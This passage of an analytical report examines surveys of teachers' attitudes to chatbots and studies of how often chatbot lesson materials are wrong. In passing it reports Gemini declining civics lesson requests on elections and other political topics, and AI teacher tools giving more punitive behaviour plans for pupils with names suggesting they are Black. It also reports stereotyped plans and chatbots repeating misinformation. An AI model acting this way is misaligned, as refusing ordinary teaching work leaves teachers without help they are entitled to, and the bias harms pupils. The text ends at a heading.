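Agreeing with the first nine statements is favourable to generative AI, or at least suggests that it is useful, while agreeing with the last three is unfavourable. Researchers usually reverse the scores for unfavourable statements before averaging, so that strong agreement counts as 1 instead of 5. The paper describes its scoring in some detail but doesn't mention reversing any scores.

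The score is hard to interpret if the three statements about drawbacks aren't reverse-scored. A student who strongly agreed with all nine favourable statements and strongly disagreed with all three drawbacks would score 4, while one who strongly agreed with all twelve statements would score 5.

Part of the problem arose when the researchers adapted an existing questionnaire about ChatGPT. They changed "I have the resources necessary to use ChatGPT" to a statement that generative AI is expensive, so agreement changed from favourable to unfavourable. They cite high reliability for the original questionnaire, with Cronbach's alpha between 0.83 and 0.93, but give no reliability figures for their own 12 statements. Cronbach's alpha measures how consistently people answer the items in a scale, with a maximum of 1.

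Mixing benefits and drawbacks in one scale can remove that consistency. In *Approaches Towards Revising Instrumentation-Based Reliability Coefficients*, Clemons and Lindner tested a questionnaire on AI adoption with ten agricultural educators. Its scale of perceived benefits and drawbacks had an alpha of −0.01, which means the answers had no internal consistency. They suggest that the scale may have covered more than one attitude and included items whose scoring needed reversing. Ten people is too few for a precise estimate, but the Ghana questionnaire combines benefits and drawbacks in the same way.

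Even with correct scoring, accuracy would have little effect on the average score, because it appears in only one of the 12 statements. If every fourth-year moved one point towards distrust on that statement, their average score would fall by only 0.08. If they all moved from strongly disagreeing that there was inaccuracy to strongly agreeing, it would fall by 0.33, which is still inside the interval of −0.39 to 0.27. The fourth-years could have learned that chatbots make many mistakes, and this analysis might not have detected it.

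The three statements about colleagues also make up a quarter of the score. A student who likes chatbots but asks a more experienced teacher to check every plan a chatbot writes might disagree that she needs less help, and so get a lower attitude score than a student who teaches the plans without reading them first. Other statements describe experiences that some students had not had. The 32 who had never used generative AI for teaching still had to rate whether it had made them feel more confident in preparing and teaching.

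### Two readings of 2.80

The statement closest to a measure of trust is "There is inaccuracy and distrust in GenAI applications' information." The students rated it 2.80 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.81. If 5 meant strong agreement, as the methods section describes, the students on average slightly disagreed with the statement. If Nyaaba and colleagues reversed the score without mentioning it, the average agreement was $6 - 2.80 = 3.20$, and the students slightly agreed.

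The researchers conclude that the students were concerned about both accuracy and cost. The average for the statement about expense was 3.21. On the scoring the researchers describe, the students slightly agreed that generative AI was expensive but slightly disagreed that it was inaccurate, which suggests concern about cost only. If both scores were reversed, the averages would suggest concern about accuracy only. The averages support both concerns only if the researchers reversed the scores for just one of the two statements.

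The statement also combines two opinions, so a student who expects mistakes but is comfortable using chatbots has no clear way to answer. On either reading, the average is close to the middle of the scale. Like other agreement ratings, it doesn't measure how often students expect chatbots to make mistakes.

### Use and attitude in the same person

Nyaaba and colleagues recorded how often each student used generative AI and each student's attitude score, but they did not report whether the two were related. They compared each measure with age, gender and year. The idea that use rises while attitudes stay the same comes from comparing these separate results. Within every year group, the heaviest users might have had much more or much less favourable attitudes than the other students.

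Other surveys have tested the link between attitudes and use, with differing results. *Excited, Skeptical, or Worried?* (2025) surveyed computing students and found that those at college or university who used generative AI more tended to feel more optimistic, excited and grateful about it. Closer to the Ghana survey, Partey, Quayson and colleagues (2026), in *Determinants of Generative AI Adoption in Teacher Education*, surveyed 783 pre-service teachers in Ghana and found that attitude had no effect on use in a model that also included social pressure, students' sense of control and how well the tool suited the task. Students with favourable attitudes may still have used it more, since attitude may be correlated with the other factors in the model.

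The survey covered 167 students at four institutions. About four in five used generative AI for teaching in a typical week. Second-years probably used it less than students in later years, and opinions of its usefulness leaned favourable. But the researchers did not examine any of the explanations or lesson materials the students received, so the survey provides no error rate to compare with the students' opinions.

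## Have teachers' use and attitudes moved together since 2023?

Teachers' use of chatbots has risen steeply since 2023. In several surveys, teachers have come to see AI as more useful, but some of their worries have also grown. The Ghana survey questioned students only once, so it could not have shown such changes. Researchers elsewhere have repeated their surveys, usually with a new group of teachers each time. This lets them track averages, but an average can change because different teachers answered, even if no teacher's views changed.

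Most of these surveys ask about "AI" or "generative AI" rather than chatbots, but the two overlap heavily. In 2025, for example, 95.2% of Czech teachers with any experience of AI had used ChatGPT.

### Czech teachers in 2023 and 2025

Kopecký and colleagues surveyed 2,175 Czech primary and secondary teachers between April and June 2023, about half a year after ChatGPT's release. Researchers at Charles University and the University of Ostrava ran a second survey between March and May 2025 and compared the two in *Is AI Inevitable?* (2026). They got 317 usable responses and adapted ten of their 19 attitude statements from the earlier questionnaire.

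| Question or statement | 2023 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Does not use AI | 47% | 9.8% |
| Is afraid of AI | 35% | 19% |
| AI is positive for the future | 45.5% | 58% |
| AI will make people less intelligent | about 45% | 45% |
| Fears that AI could replace some aspects of own work | 6.9% | 29% |
| AI in education is inevitable | 83% | 66% |
| Feels prepared to use AI in teaching | 24% | 44% |

Teachers' fear of AI fell by almost half, but their fear of being partly replaced by it quadrupled. Fewer teachers thought AI in education was inevitable, even though far more were using it. Whether attitudes seem to have improved, worsened or stayed the same depends on which question teachers were asked.

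The share using AI for lesson planning rose from 12.3% in 2023 to 34.4% in 2025. The 2025 figure covers 259 respondents, apparently those who use AI in their work. Out of all 317 respondents, the share would be about 28%, so if the 2023 figure covers all teachers, use for planning more than doubled. The share using AI to verify information also rose, from 13.4% to 34.7%. A teacher who checks one chatbot's answer with another may miss errors if both have the same gaps.

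The two samples differ in more than size. The researchers recruited the 2025 teachers through university networks, social media groups and schools that work with their faculties, and 60.9% taught at the upper level of grammar schools, which are academically selective. They warn that the volunteers may have been more interested in technology than most teachers. Suppose that nothing had changed since 2023 except who answered. To turn 47% non-users into 9.8%, users would have to be about eight times as likely as non-users to fill in the second survey:

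$$\frac{0.47/0.53}{0.098/0.902} \approx 8.2.$$

That is hard to believe, so use must have risen a good deal. The same calculation for fear of AI gives only 2.3. Teachers who don't fear AI might well be twice as likely to answer a questionnaire about it, so who chose to respond could explain much of the fall in fear.

It can't easily account for the growing fear of being replaced, since enthusiasts should worry less about this than other teachers. A change in wording might explain it, because the 2025 statement refers to "some aspects of my work", and a teacher can expect to hand over her report-writing without fearing for her job. The researchers acknowledge that the surveys differ in method and terminology. They also compare one 2023 figure, 34%, with both the 44.8% of teachers in 2025 who had come across pupils cheating with AI and the 48% who agreed that pupils use it to cheat. Those two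 results measure different things, so at least one of the comparisons must be inexact.

Training explains little of the change in fear. The share of teachers with some training in AI rose from 13% to 69%, and in 2025 trained teachers scored 2.34 out of 5 for fear of AI, compared with 2.62 for untrained teachers. Even if training caused that whole gap, the rise in the share of trained teachers would have lowered the average by only about 0.16 points.

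### Repeating the same questions

A much larger pair of surveys in Japan shows smaller changes. For *Teachers’ Anxiety and Students’ Expectations Toward Generative AI in Education*, Saito, Hashimoto and Yamaguchi (2026) surveyed 2,616 teachers in March 2024 and 2,506 in March 2025, from schools, colleges and universities. Both surveys used the same 20 items, ten on possible benefits of generative AI and ten on risks, each on a scale from 1 to 5.

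None of the teachers' 20 averages moved by more than 0.10. Of the ten risks, teachers were already most concerned in 2024 about the accuracy and reliability of AI's output, and that average rose from 3.95 to 4.02. If the samples were random, the published standard deviations imply a 95% interval of about 0.02 to 0.12 for that rise, so the change is probably real but very small. Teachers' concern about over-reliance rose from 3.63 to 3.73, and their expectation that AI would improve teaching and learning rose from 3.23 to 3.30. Concern about AI replacing teachers stayed at 2.71, unlike in the Czech surveys.

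Saito and colleagues did not relate these answers to how often the teachers used AI. Researchers at Ulster University measured both for *From Novelty to Normalisation*. They surveyed 68 teaching staff in February 2024, 35 in 2025 and 74 in 2026. Between the first and last surveys, agreement that they had experience with chatbots rose by 0.75 points on a five-point scale, and agreement that they used AI tools in their work rose by 0.82. The researchers detected no change in whether staff thought AI could benefit students or would trust it to mark students' work.

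With samples this small, a change in attitudes could have gone undetected. If individual ratings have a standard deviation of about one point, the estimated change between 2024 and 2026 has a margin of error of about a third of a point either way. Measured trust in marking also had little room to fall, because nearly half of all respondents, including students, chose "strongly disagree", the lowest option, which leaves no way to record a further loss of trust.

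The marking question is still one of the more informative ones because it names a task. Staff who use chatbots at work but would not let one mark an essay trust them with some tasks and not others. Whether they are right about marking depends on how accurately chatbots mark, which the survey did not measure.

For *Teaching in the Age of AI*, Kaila, Lempinen and Nevaranta surveyed 177 university teachers in Finland in late spring 2024 and 125 teachers at technical universities across the Nordic and Baltic countries in early 2025. On a scale from 1 ("not at all") to 5 ("very much"), use of AI to search for information rose from 2.82 to 3.29. Use for creating assignments rose from 1.99 to 2.14, but the change was not statistically significant. Agreement with "I always assess the accuracy of the content produced by AI" fell from 4.62 to 4.42.

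If the same people had answered both surveys, this would suggest that teachers were checking less as they looked up more. But the second survey targeted a different group, and Kaila and colleagues link the lower score to its focus on technical fields. That explanation is doubtful, because they also report that technology teachers put more weight on assessing accuracy than other teachers do. The change of countries and universities could still explain the lower score. Both averages are close to the top of the scale, so they may reflect what teachers think they should do more than what they actually do.

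### Seventeen teachers interviewed twice

*Game-Changer or Hype?* (2026) is the only one of these studies that deliberately went back to the same teachers. It interviewed 17 secondary school teachers in Israel in June 2023 and again six to eight months later. All had started using generative AI on their own initiative, 14 of them as soon as it came out.

On average, the teachers described 2.35 uses of AI in their own teaching work, such as planning lessons or writing tests, at the first interview and 4.41 at the second. Their remarks expressing concern about content quality and bias rose from 8 to 19. This increase fell just short of statistical significance (p = .054), but the researchers' test did not account for the drop in codable remarks, from 216 to 166. As a share of all codable remarks, these concerns tripled, from 3.7% to 11.4%.

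Neither way of counting shows how many teachers became more concerned, because the researchers counted statements rather than people. Two or three talkative teachers could have produced the whole rise. The researchers also note that many of the challenges teachers raised were risks they anticipated, not problems they had met in class. GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, remained free to use throughout, so teachers on the free version had much the same chatbot at both interviews. If their concern grew, it was more likely because they had learned more about the chatbot's faults than because it had become less accurate. As the novelty wore off, the teachers used AI more and talked more about its errors, while their remarks about curiosity and excitement fell from 34 to 12.

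### How much teachers use chatbots now

The best recent figures for England come from Teacher Tapp, an app on which thousands of teachers answer three questions a day, with the answers weighted to match the national workforce. *From novelty to normal* (Wespieser) reports results from November and December 2025, when about 8,000 to 10,000 teachers answered. More than half used AI for schoolwork every week, and 12% had never used it. Of those who had used it, 54% did so for lesson planning, 50% for quizzes and 45% for test materials.

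Yet only 14% of teachers had used AI to plan their most recent lesson. The two figures have different bases. Since 88% of teachers had used AI, the 54% who plan lessons with it make up about 48% of all teachers. If the 14% all belong to that group, its members use AI for about three lessons in ten:

$$\frac{0.14}{0.88 \times 0.54} \approx 0.29.$$

Teachers often reuse last year's lesson or take one from a colleague, so many lessons may need no new plan at all. The 14% is made up of 13% who had used AI for part of the plan and 1% who had used it for the whole plan. Asking teachers about their latest lesson gives a much better idea of how much AI material reaches pupils than asking whether they ever plan with AI, but it doesn't show whether they checked the material.

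Primary teachers most often use AI for lesson planning (61%), while 64% of secondary teachers use it for quizzes.

In the United States, teachers' use of AI rose between 2024 and 2025 but seems to have stopped growing since. *More Teachers Are Using AI in Their Classrooms. Here’s Why* (Langreo, 2026) reports that 34% of teachers surveyed by the research arm of the newspaper Education Week said they used AI "a little", "some" or "a lot" in 2023, 32% in 2024 and 61% in 2025. *Why Teacher AI Use Has Plateaued, and What Could Come Next* (Langreo, 2026) reported in November that use had held steady over the past year.

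Gallup polls fit this. In a poll of 2,232 public school teachers, 60% had used AI during the 2024–25 school year and 28% opposed AI tools in the classroom, according to KTVZ's *Survey*. Brenan (2026), in *Teachers Using AI Say It Frees Up Time for What Matters Most*, puts use the following year at 59% of educators. Of these users, 64% said AI had freed up time for the parts of the job that matter most to them. Only three in ten teachers used AI at least weekly, according to research that Malek Ash and Senseman cite in *Most Teachers Receive No Formal Guidance on AI Use*.

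The research organisation RAND, which also surveys American teachers, found slightly lower use, with 53% of teachers of core subjects using AI by 2025, according to Colleges4Us' *AI use is on the rise, but is guidance keeping pace?*. In an earlier RAND study, which Education Week (2024) described, 18% of teachers used AI regularly and another 15% had tried it. That study counted adaptive learning software and virtual assistants as well as chatbots, so chatbot use probably rose more steeply than these figures suggest.

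The share of teachers using AI can stay level while individual teachers change their habits. If one teacher in ten gave up AI during the year and another one in ten took it up, the poll would show no change. Teachers could also be using AI more often, or for more tasks, without adding to the number who use it. Some teachers are still reluctant, though. When Education Week (2026) asked 651 teachers in February and March how eager they were to learn about using AI in their teaching, 13% answered "not at all" and 24% "slightly".

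Trainee teachers have taken up AI quickly too. Ahmed's *Examining the Increase of AI Tool usage among pre-service teachers* found that use among first-year trainees at a rural university in Ontario rose from 54% in spring 2024 to 85% in spring 2025. Some of the 158 participants also described a stigma attached to using it. Education Week's *Fast-Moving AI Leaves Teacher Training Struggling to Keep Up* (2026) reported in November that growing concerns about AI were complicating questions about how to prepare teachers for it. The accompanying survey, EdWeek Research Center's *AI and Teacher Preparation* (2026), questioned the lecturers who train teachers, so it doesn't show how sceptical the trainees are or whether they have become more so.

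### How a flat score can hide two changes

If teachers' average attitude were the same in two successive years, they might not have changed their minds, or they might have become both more hopeful and more worried. A study of 178 instructors at one American university helps to distinguish these possibilities. In March 2024, Lyu, Zhang and colleagues (2025, *Understanding the Practices, Perceptions, and (Dis)Trust of Generative AI among Instructors*) asked them to rate six statements meant to measure trust, including one that generative AI can make instructors more efficient, and six meant to measure distrust, including "I am concerned about the accuracy of content produced by GenAI."

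The researchers used factor analysis to find groups of statements that people tended to answer alike. The trust statements formed one group and the distrust statements another. Instructors with more trust tended to have less distrust, but some scored above the median on both.

Now suppose a researcher combines the two into one attitude score. If $T$ is average trust and $D$ is average distrust, both from 1 to 5, she reverses the distrust ratings and takes the mean:

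$$A = \frac{T + (6 - D)}{2}.$$

If trust and distrust both rise from 3.0 to 3.6, the score $A$ stays at 3.0, even though teachers have formed stronger opinions on both sides.

Between the first Japanese survey, of 4,323 students, and the second, of 4,725, the students' average rating of the ten benefits rose from 3.53 to 3.71, and their average rating of the ten risks rose from 3.37 to 3.47. A combined score, with the risk ratings reversed, would have risen only from 3.08 to 3.12 because the two increases partly cancel out. The teachers' combined score would have changed even less, from 3.00 to 2.99, but their ratings of benefits and risks had barely moved either.

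In the American study, all six trust statements are favourable to AI and all six distrust statements are unfavourable. Some people tend to agree with any statement in a questionnaire, and this alone can make trust and distrust look like separate dimensions. Several of the trust statements, such as being excited to use AI in one's courses, also measure general attitude more than an expectation that the output will be right. Lyu and colleagues surveyed the instructors only once, so they can show that trust and distrust coexist but not that both have risen.

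### Rising use and falling trust

Attitudes can change quickly. In THE Journal's *Survey* (2025), the share of educators optimistic about the future of AI in education rose from 67% to 81% in a year, and the share comfortable with students using it for schoolwork rose from 31% to 59%.

Attitudes can also move back. Michigan Virtual, an online learning organisation, surveyed educators in 2024, 2025 and 2026. According to its *AI in Education*, classroom use more than doubled over the period, while average trust in AI rose to a high in 2025 and then fell almost to its 2024 level. The 2026 survey had only 136 respondents, in several kinds of job, so the fall might partly reflect who answered. If trust did fall, accuracy alone is unlikely to explain it, because developers kept releasing more capable models. Educators might have moved on to harder tasks, noticed errors they had missed before,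 or changed their minds about something other than accuracy.

*The Educator Confidence Report Findings You Might Have Scrolled Past*, from the educational publisher HMH, reports that the share of educators using AI rose from 67% to 80% while their confidence stayed flat. HMH concludes that educators need guidance on using AI well, which suggests that it means confidence in their own skill. Teachers can lack that confidence and still believe everything a chatbot tells them.

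Students show a clearer split between use and approval. MeriTalk SLG's *AI Use for Homework Jumps, Schools Urged to Clarify Rules* describes RAND surveys in which the share of American students who used AI for homework rose from 48% in May 2025 to 62% that December. Over ten months, the share who thought that greater use of AI for schoolwork harms critical thinking rose by more than ten points, to 67%. At Ulster, students' agreement that AI has value in education fell by 0.28 points between 2025 and 2026, although they had more experience with chatbots than in 2024. These students were not necessarily finding more mistakes, since a student can believe that a chatbot's answers are correct and that relying on them is bad for her, but still use it to meet a deadline.

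### What the surveys ask about accuracy

Teachers' attitudes do change, but these surveys can't show whether they follow chatbots' accuracy, because none includes a question whose answer could be compared with an error rate. The Japanese survey comes closest among the trend studies, since it included a question specifically about accuracy and used the same wording twice. In the second Czech survey, 62% of teachers agreed that they were concerned about risks, but the statement combined misinformation with ethics and data protection, so a teacher worried only about pupils' data would have agreed as well. The statement was also new in 2025, so there is no earlier figure to compare it with. Teacher Tapp's non-users often cite reliability as a concern, but this doesn't show how often they think chatbots are wrong.

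Even a clear question about concern, like the Japanese one, doesn't measure how many errors teachers expect, because concern also depends on how much harm a mistake would do. A chemistry teacher who expects one error in 50 may be very concerned if the error could be in the safety instructions for an experiment, while a colleague who expects one error in five may be relaxed because she checks everything.

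Teachers can reasonably become more concerned about accuracy even as chatbots improve, because using chatbots more can expose them to more mistakes. Suppose a teacher asks for five quizzes a month in 2024 and one in five contains a mistake, so she has one faulty quiz a month to correct. By 2026 she asks for 20 a month and only one in ten contains a mistake, so she has two to correct. If she then tells a survey that she is more concerned about accuracy than she used to be, she may still know that the chatbot has improved.

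## How often are chatbot lesson materials wrong?

To tell whether teachers trust chatbots too much or too little, we need to know how often chatbots are wrong. A lesson plan has no single error rate, because it can be wrong in several ways, and different kinds of error require different judges and standards.

| Kind of error | Example in the railway lesson | Who can judge it | Standard |
|---|---|---|---|
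| Factual error | The wrong opening year for the town's station | Anyone with a reliable source | Records and reference works |
| Wrong answer or worked solution | A slip in calculating a train's average speed | Someone who can work the problem | A correct solution |
| Curriculum mismatch | A question on the width of Brunel's tracks | A teacher of that course | The syllabus and textbook |
| Weak teaching design | Fifty minutes of copying out dates | An experienced teacher | A rubric, or how pupils perform |
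| Bias or omission | Nothing about the labourers who built the line | A subject specialist, or someone comparing many outputs | An agreed view of what to include, and equal treatment of similar pupils |

The error rate also depends on what we count. If the lesson makes 40 factual statements and only the station's date is wrong, 2.5% of its statements are wrong. The same mistake makes one of the ten answers in its quiz wrong, or 10%. If a researcher counted lessons with at least one error, a batch of lessons like this one would have an error rate of 100%.

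### Factual errors in recent models

In August 2026 OpenAI replaced the default model in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) reports tests on three sets of prompts that the company chose because models tend to get them wrong: fact-heavy conversations, conversations in which users had flagged an error, and difficult medical, legal and financial questions. Another language model with web access checked the answers for false claims. On all three sets, GPT-5.6 Sol, the version for paying users, had an error rate about 60% lower than the previous default, GPT-5.5 Instant. GPT-5.6 Luna is a smaller model that apparently went to free users. Its error rate was over 60% lower than the previous default's on the medical, legal and financial questions, but only about 30% lower on the other two sets. So on fact-heavy prompts, a teacher with a free account could expect about 70 errors for every 40 that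 a paying colleague gets.

GPT-5.5 Instant was itself an improvement. According to Claimer's *Public evidence library*, OpenAI reported that it made 52.5% fewer false claims than GPT-5.3 Instant on medical, legal and financial prompts. If the prompts and the marking stayed the same, the two steps together cut errors by about four fifths:

$$1 - (1 - 0.525)(1 - 0.60) = 0.81.$$

Results on the conversations that users flagged probably overstate progress. These conversations were chosen because an earlier model got them wrong, so a new model that made just as many mistakes, but different ones, would still score better. OpenAI also warns that none of the three sets measures how often ChatGPT is wrong in ordinary use.

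Aigazine gives OpenAI's error rates for three earlier models that reason at length before answering, measured on prompts meant to resemble ordinary use. GPT-5 Thinking got 1.1% of its claims wrong, GPT-5.1 Thinking 1.5% and GPT-5.2 Thinking 0.8%. GPT-5.1 Thinking was worse than the model it replaced, so a teacher can't assume that every update is more accurate.

None of these comparisons goes back to 2023, and the error rates of different tests can't be combined into one series. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026) comes closest to covering the period, but only for one narrow kind of error. It repeats an earlier test of how often models name software packages that don't exist when writing code. The best result in the original test was 3.59%, from GPT-4 Turbo, which OpenAI first released in late 2023. Five models tested in 2026 ranged from 3.63% to 5.02%, all better than the original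 average for commercial models (5.2%) but none better than the original best. Some were small, cheap models, such as Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4-mini, so the strongest models of 2026 might do better. A computing teacher could still get a worksheet with instructions to install a package that doesn't exist.

In the same test, the models' ranking depended on how errors were counted. GPT-5.4-mini had the highest error rate per package named (5.02%) but the lowest per request (2.15%), because it refused 31.5% of requests and a refusal contains no errors. Among the requests it answered, the rate was $2.15 / 0.685 \approx 3.1\%$, close to the highest per-request rate of the five models, 3.39%.

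### Current affairs, other languages and other wordings

The largest test relevant to current-affairs lessons is *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union, an alliance of public broadcasters. In May and June 2025, journalists from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries asked the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity 30 questions about the news. They rated 2,709 answers and found at least one significant problem in 45% of them.

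That figure includes problems other than factual errors. Sourcing was the most common problem. In 31% of answers, the chatbot gave no source, or one that didn't support the claim. The journalists found significant problems with accuracy, including altered quotations, in 20% of answers, and too little context in 14%. Gemini had sourcing problems in 72% of its answers, which largely explains why its overall rate was twice that of any other chatbot.

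The rate also varied widely by question. Excluding sourcing problems, 48% of answers about whether Donald Trump was starting a trade war had a significant problem, compared with 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup. Fast-moving stories and disputed opinions caused the most problems, but 18% of answers to the simple factual question "Is Türkiye in the EU?" also had a significant problem.

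The BBC had run a similar study a few months earlier. Among answers that BBC journalists rated, the share with a significant problem fell from 51% in the first study to 37% in the second. Both figures are now out of date because all of these chatbots have had new models since.

Two more recent tests, both from August 2026, had mixed results. *AI chatbots may be better than search engines* (Huo, 2026) describes a test in which the American broadcaster NPR and the rating company NewsGuard asked about false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia. Popular chatbots mostly debunked the stories and were less likely than search engines to repeat them uncritically. The AI summaries that appear above search results did worse. But when the fact-checkers Full Fact (2026) asked about fake images and false claims circulating online, several models repeated misinformation, in some cases after Full Fact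 had published a correction. Chatbots that can search the web don't necessarily find or use such corrections.

Jordaan (2026), in *Three separate audits, three research teams, one common failure*, reports that chatbots sometimes state accurate facts but fail on context and judgement, in ways that subtly lend credibility to conspiracy theories. A teacher who checked only the facts in such an answer would miss the problem.

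Language makes a difference too, though the best evidence comes from a deliberately hard test. *HalluScore* (2026) asked a range of models Arabic questions chosen to provoke false answers. GPT-5 gave false information in 25% of its answers and Claude Opus in 33%. Jais, a model built for Arabic, exceeded 80%, so a specialised tool isn't necessarily safer. These rates are a poor guide to errors in an ordinary Arabic worksheet, and without the same questions in English they can't show how much of the problem is the language. Models that wrote longer answers, such as Claude Opus, tended to give slightly more partly wrong answers, apparently because they added more than the question required. This may matter for lesson plans, which are usually long.

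A model may also answer a question correctly when asked one way and wrongly when asked another, according to *From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (2026), a review of OpenAI's models. If the history teacher asks about her town's station twice and gets two different years, she knows at least one is wrong. She would learn much less from matching answers, since both could be wrong.

### Answer keys and worked solutions

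*StudentBench* (Northcutt, Hasmani and colleagues, 2026) has the largest set of AI-written practice problems. In summer 2026, AI tutors planned and taught one-hour sessions for students preparing for the GRE, an American admission test for graduate school, and wrote practice problems with answer keys. Students could press a button to disagree with a key, and did so for 523 of 21,769 mathematics problems (2.4%) and 120 of 23,694 verbal problems (0.5%).

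These are disputes, not verified errors. Students might dispute a correct key because they had made a mistake themselves, and would not dispute a wrong key if they believed it. In *Test-Driven, AI-Assisted Learning* (2026), an account of a course built on AI-written materials, seven of 18 students said they could rarely or only sometimes tell when an AI explanation was wrong. The rate for verbal problems may also be low partly because it is hard to prove a vocabulary answer wrong.

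Still, the disputes seem to reflect real quality. Northcutt and colleagues had expert tutors compare pairs of AI-written lesson plans without knowing which model had written them. In mathematics, the models whose examples and answer keys the experts judged more accurate also drew fewer disputes (rank correlation 0.90). The choice of model mattered a lot. Students disputed about 11% of the mathematics answers from GPT-5.4 mini. If all 13 AI tutors had set equal numbers of problems, it would account for about a third of the disputes, and the others would have an average dispute rate of about 1.7%.

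The pairwise comparisons alone can't provide an error rate. An expert who prefers plan A to plan B for accuracy may have found one error in A and three in B, or none in A and one in B.

Giving a chatbot the correct answers makes errors less likely but doesn't eliminate them. *Can we trust LLMs as a tutor for our students?* (2025) tested a language model that was given the correct answers and wrote feedback on 70 students' mock statistics exams. Of 2,389 pieces of feedback, 167 (7.0%) contained an error. The researchers counted anything that might confuse a student as an error, including single wrong words and bad translations, so the share that explained statistics incorrectly was lower.

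Reviewers in other subjects have been more favourable. In *What Don't You Understand?* (2026), lecturers in immunology and physiology judged AI-written accounts of the misconceptions behind students' wrong answers. They rated 93.8% "excellent" and noticed no invented facts. But such an account only has to describe a misconception that a student might plausibly hold, which is easier than writing a correct answer key.

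*Test-Driven, AI-Assisted Learning* is closer to a teacher's routine work. An audit of the course's files counted 273 blocks of questions with answer keys and found the keys "mostly correct", but gave no percentage.

### From one item to a whole lesson

Suppose each item has a probability $p$ of being wrong, independently of the others. The chance that a document with $n$ items contains at least one error is

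$$1 - (1-p)^n.$$

| Share of items wrong | Chance of an error in 10 items | Chance of an error in 50 items |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 5% | 22% |
| 0.8% | 8% | 33% |
| 2.4% | 22% | 70% |
| 11% | 69% | over 99% |

The second row uses the share of claims that GPT-5.2 Thinking got wrong. OpenAI's figures, as reported by Aigazine, put that share at 0.8%, but 5.8% of the model's responses contained at least one major error. A plan with a quiz, a source exercise and teacher's notes could easily include 50 claims. With 0.8% of claims wrong, about one such plan in three would have a mistake. A teacher who has read hundreds of correct sentences might reasonably conclude that the chatbot is reliable and still hand out a wrong date every few weeks.

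The formula overstates the share of faulty documents if errors cluster, and the statistics exam suggests that they do. If its 167 errors had been spread randomly over the 38 tasks, we would expect fewer than one task to be free of errors, but 13 were. So some topics produce many errors, while others produce few or none. A teacher who plans a lesson on an error-prone topic will get several errors in it, and her experience with other topics will not have warned her.

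### Content that doesn't fit the course

Published rates of curriculum mismatch are much harder to find than rates of factual error, probably because each course needs its own judge to compare materials with the curriculum. Teachers' reports, such as the one from Punjab that Farooq and colleagues recorded, suggest that mismatches can be common, but one teacher's test can't show how common they are across chatbots in general.

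The usual remedy is to give the chatbot the course documents. Common Sense Media's *AI Teacher Assistants*, a risk assessment by an American charity that reviews technology for children, advises teachers to consider uploading their lesson plans and curriculum guides before asking for anything. This should help, because a chatbot that hasn't seen the scheme of work can only guess what the class has covered. But *Test-Driven, AI-Assisted Learning* describes a system whose AI-written answer keys kept showing the same faults, so its staff eventually added four checks. Only one tests whether answers are true, by checking the mathematics. The others test whether the material agrees with the textbook, keeps within the week's topics, and follows a sensible teaching order.

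Providing course documents can also lead to a new kind of error, in which the model treats administrative rules as subject matter. Isley, Gilbert and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Quality of AI-Generated Exams*, gave a model the syllabus and past homework for each of dozens of university courses and had it write exam questions. One rejected question for a biochemistry course asked which mistake would get a student's final report returned unmarked.

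### Accurate but dull

The most detailed study of AI-written lesson plans, *Civic Education in the Age of AI* (2025), examined teaching design and omissions but did not count factual errors. In August 2024, Trust, Maloy and colleagues asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot for lessons on each of the 53 standards in the Massachusetts civics curriculum for 13- and 14-year-olds. They used two prompts per standard, one for a lesson plan and one for a "highly interactive" lesson plan. Gemini declined eight requests on political topics, including elections, which left 310 plans containing 2,230 activities.

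The researchers classified each activity by Bloom's taxonomy, a scale of thinking skills running from remembering, understanding and applying up to analysing, evaluating and creating. Only about 10% of activities reached the upper three levels, while 45% required pupils only to remember or listen. The chatbots' labels did not reliably show the level of thinking required, because many tasks with the instruction to "analyse" actually required pupils to explain what the teacher had said.

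Asking for a highly interactive lesson made the activities only somewhat more demanding. In Gemini's plans, the share of activities at the lowest level fell from 61% to 43%, but most of the shift was to understanding and applying, not to the upper levels. Of Gemini's 65 optional extension activities at the end of lessons, 55 reached the upper levels, compared with 58 of its 615 in-class activities. A teacher who ran out of time and dropped the extensions would lose about half of the upper-level activities.

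Whether 10% is a failure depends on the lesson. Pupils must know what the three branches of government are before they can evaluate them, and an introductory lesson may rightly spend most of its time on that. The models behind ChatGPT and Gemini in the study, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash, are also now more than two years old, and newer models may plan better lessons from the same prompts.

Design quality also varies with the kind of document. In *Instructional Agents* (2025), human reviewers scored AI-made university course materials from 1 to 5. With GPT-4o, one course got 4.00 for its learning objectives and 1.36 for its syllabus. Slides were also weak. A teacher impressed by the objectives would have been wrong to expect an equally good syllabus.

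### Bias and what the plans leave out

Trust and colleagues also looked for multicultural content, which they defined to include civil rights, voting rights and the experience of marginalised groups, and found none in 94% of activities. This figure sounds worse than it is because it counts every warm-up and closing reflection, including those in lessons on topics such as the structure of state government. Counting by plan is fairer, and even if no plan had more than one activity with such content, more than half of the 310 plans had none. Some plans lacked it even where the standard called for it directly, as with Native American influences on American government.

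A specialist reading the plan can at least notice an omission of this kind, but some biases are not visible in any single output. Common Sense Media (2025) tested AI tools made for teachers, including Google's Gemini assistant for Google Classroom, Khanmigo, Curipod and MagicSchool. When its testers asked for plans to manage pupils' behaviour, the tools recommended more punitive measures for pupils whose names suggested that they were Black, according to Chalkbeat's *AI teacher tools display racial bias when generating student behavior plans* (2025). The difference appears only when someone submits the same request many times with different names, which a teacher planning for one pupil would not do.

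The testers also found lesson plans that relied on stereotypes, and some that failed to debunk the false story that Haitian immigrants were eating pets. Privacy International's *AI teacher tools display racial bias when generating student behavior plans* notes that the companies said they couldn't reproduce the findings. Because chatbots' answers vary, a company could fail to reproduce a real bias in a few attempts, and testers could mistake chance variation for bias. Common Sense Media rated the tools a "moderate risk", an overall judgement that can't be turned into a percentage of faulty plans. Its later assessment of Gemini for schools (Common Sense Media, 2026) again warned of subtle biases in lesson plans.

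### Compared with materials that people make

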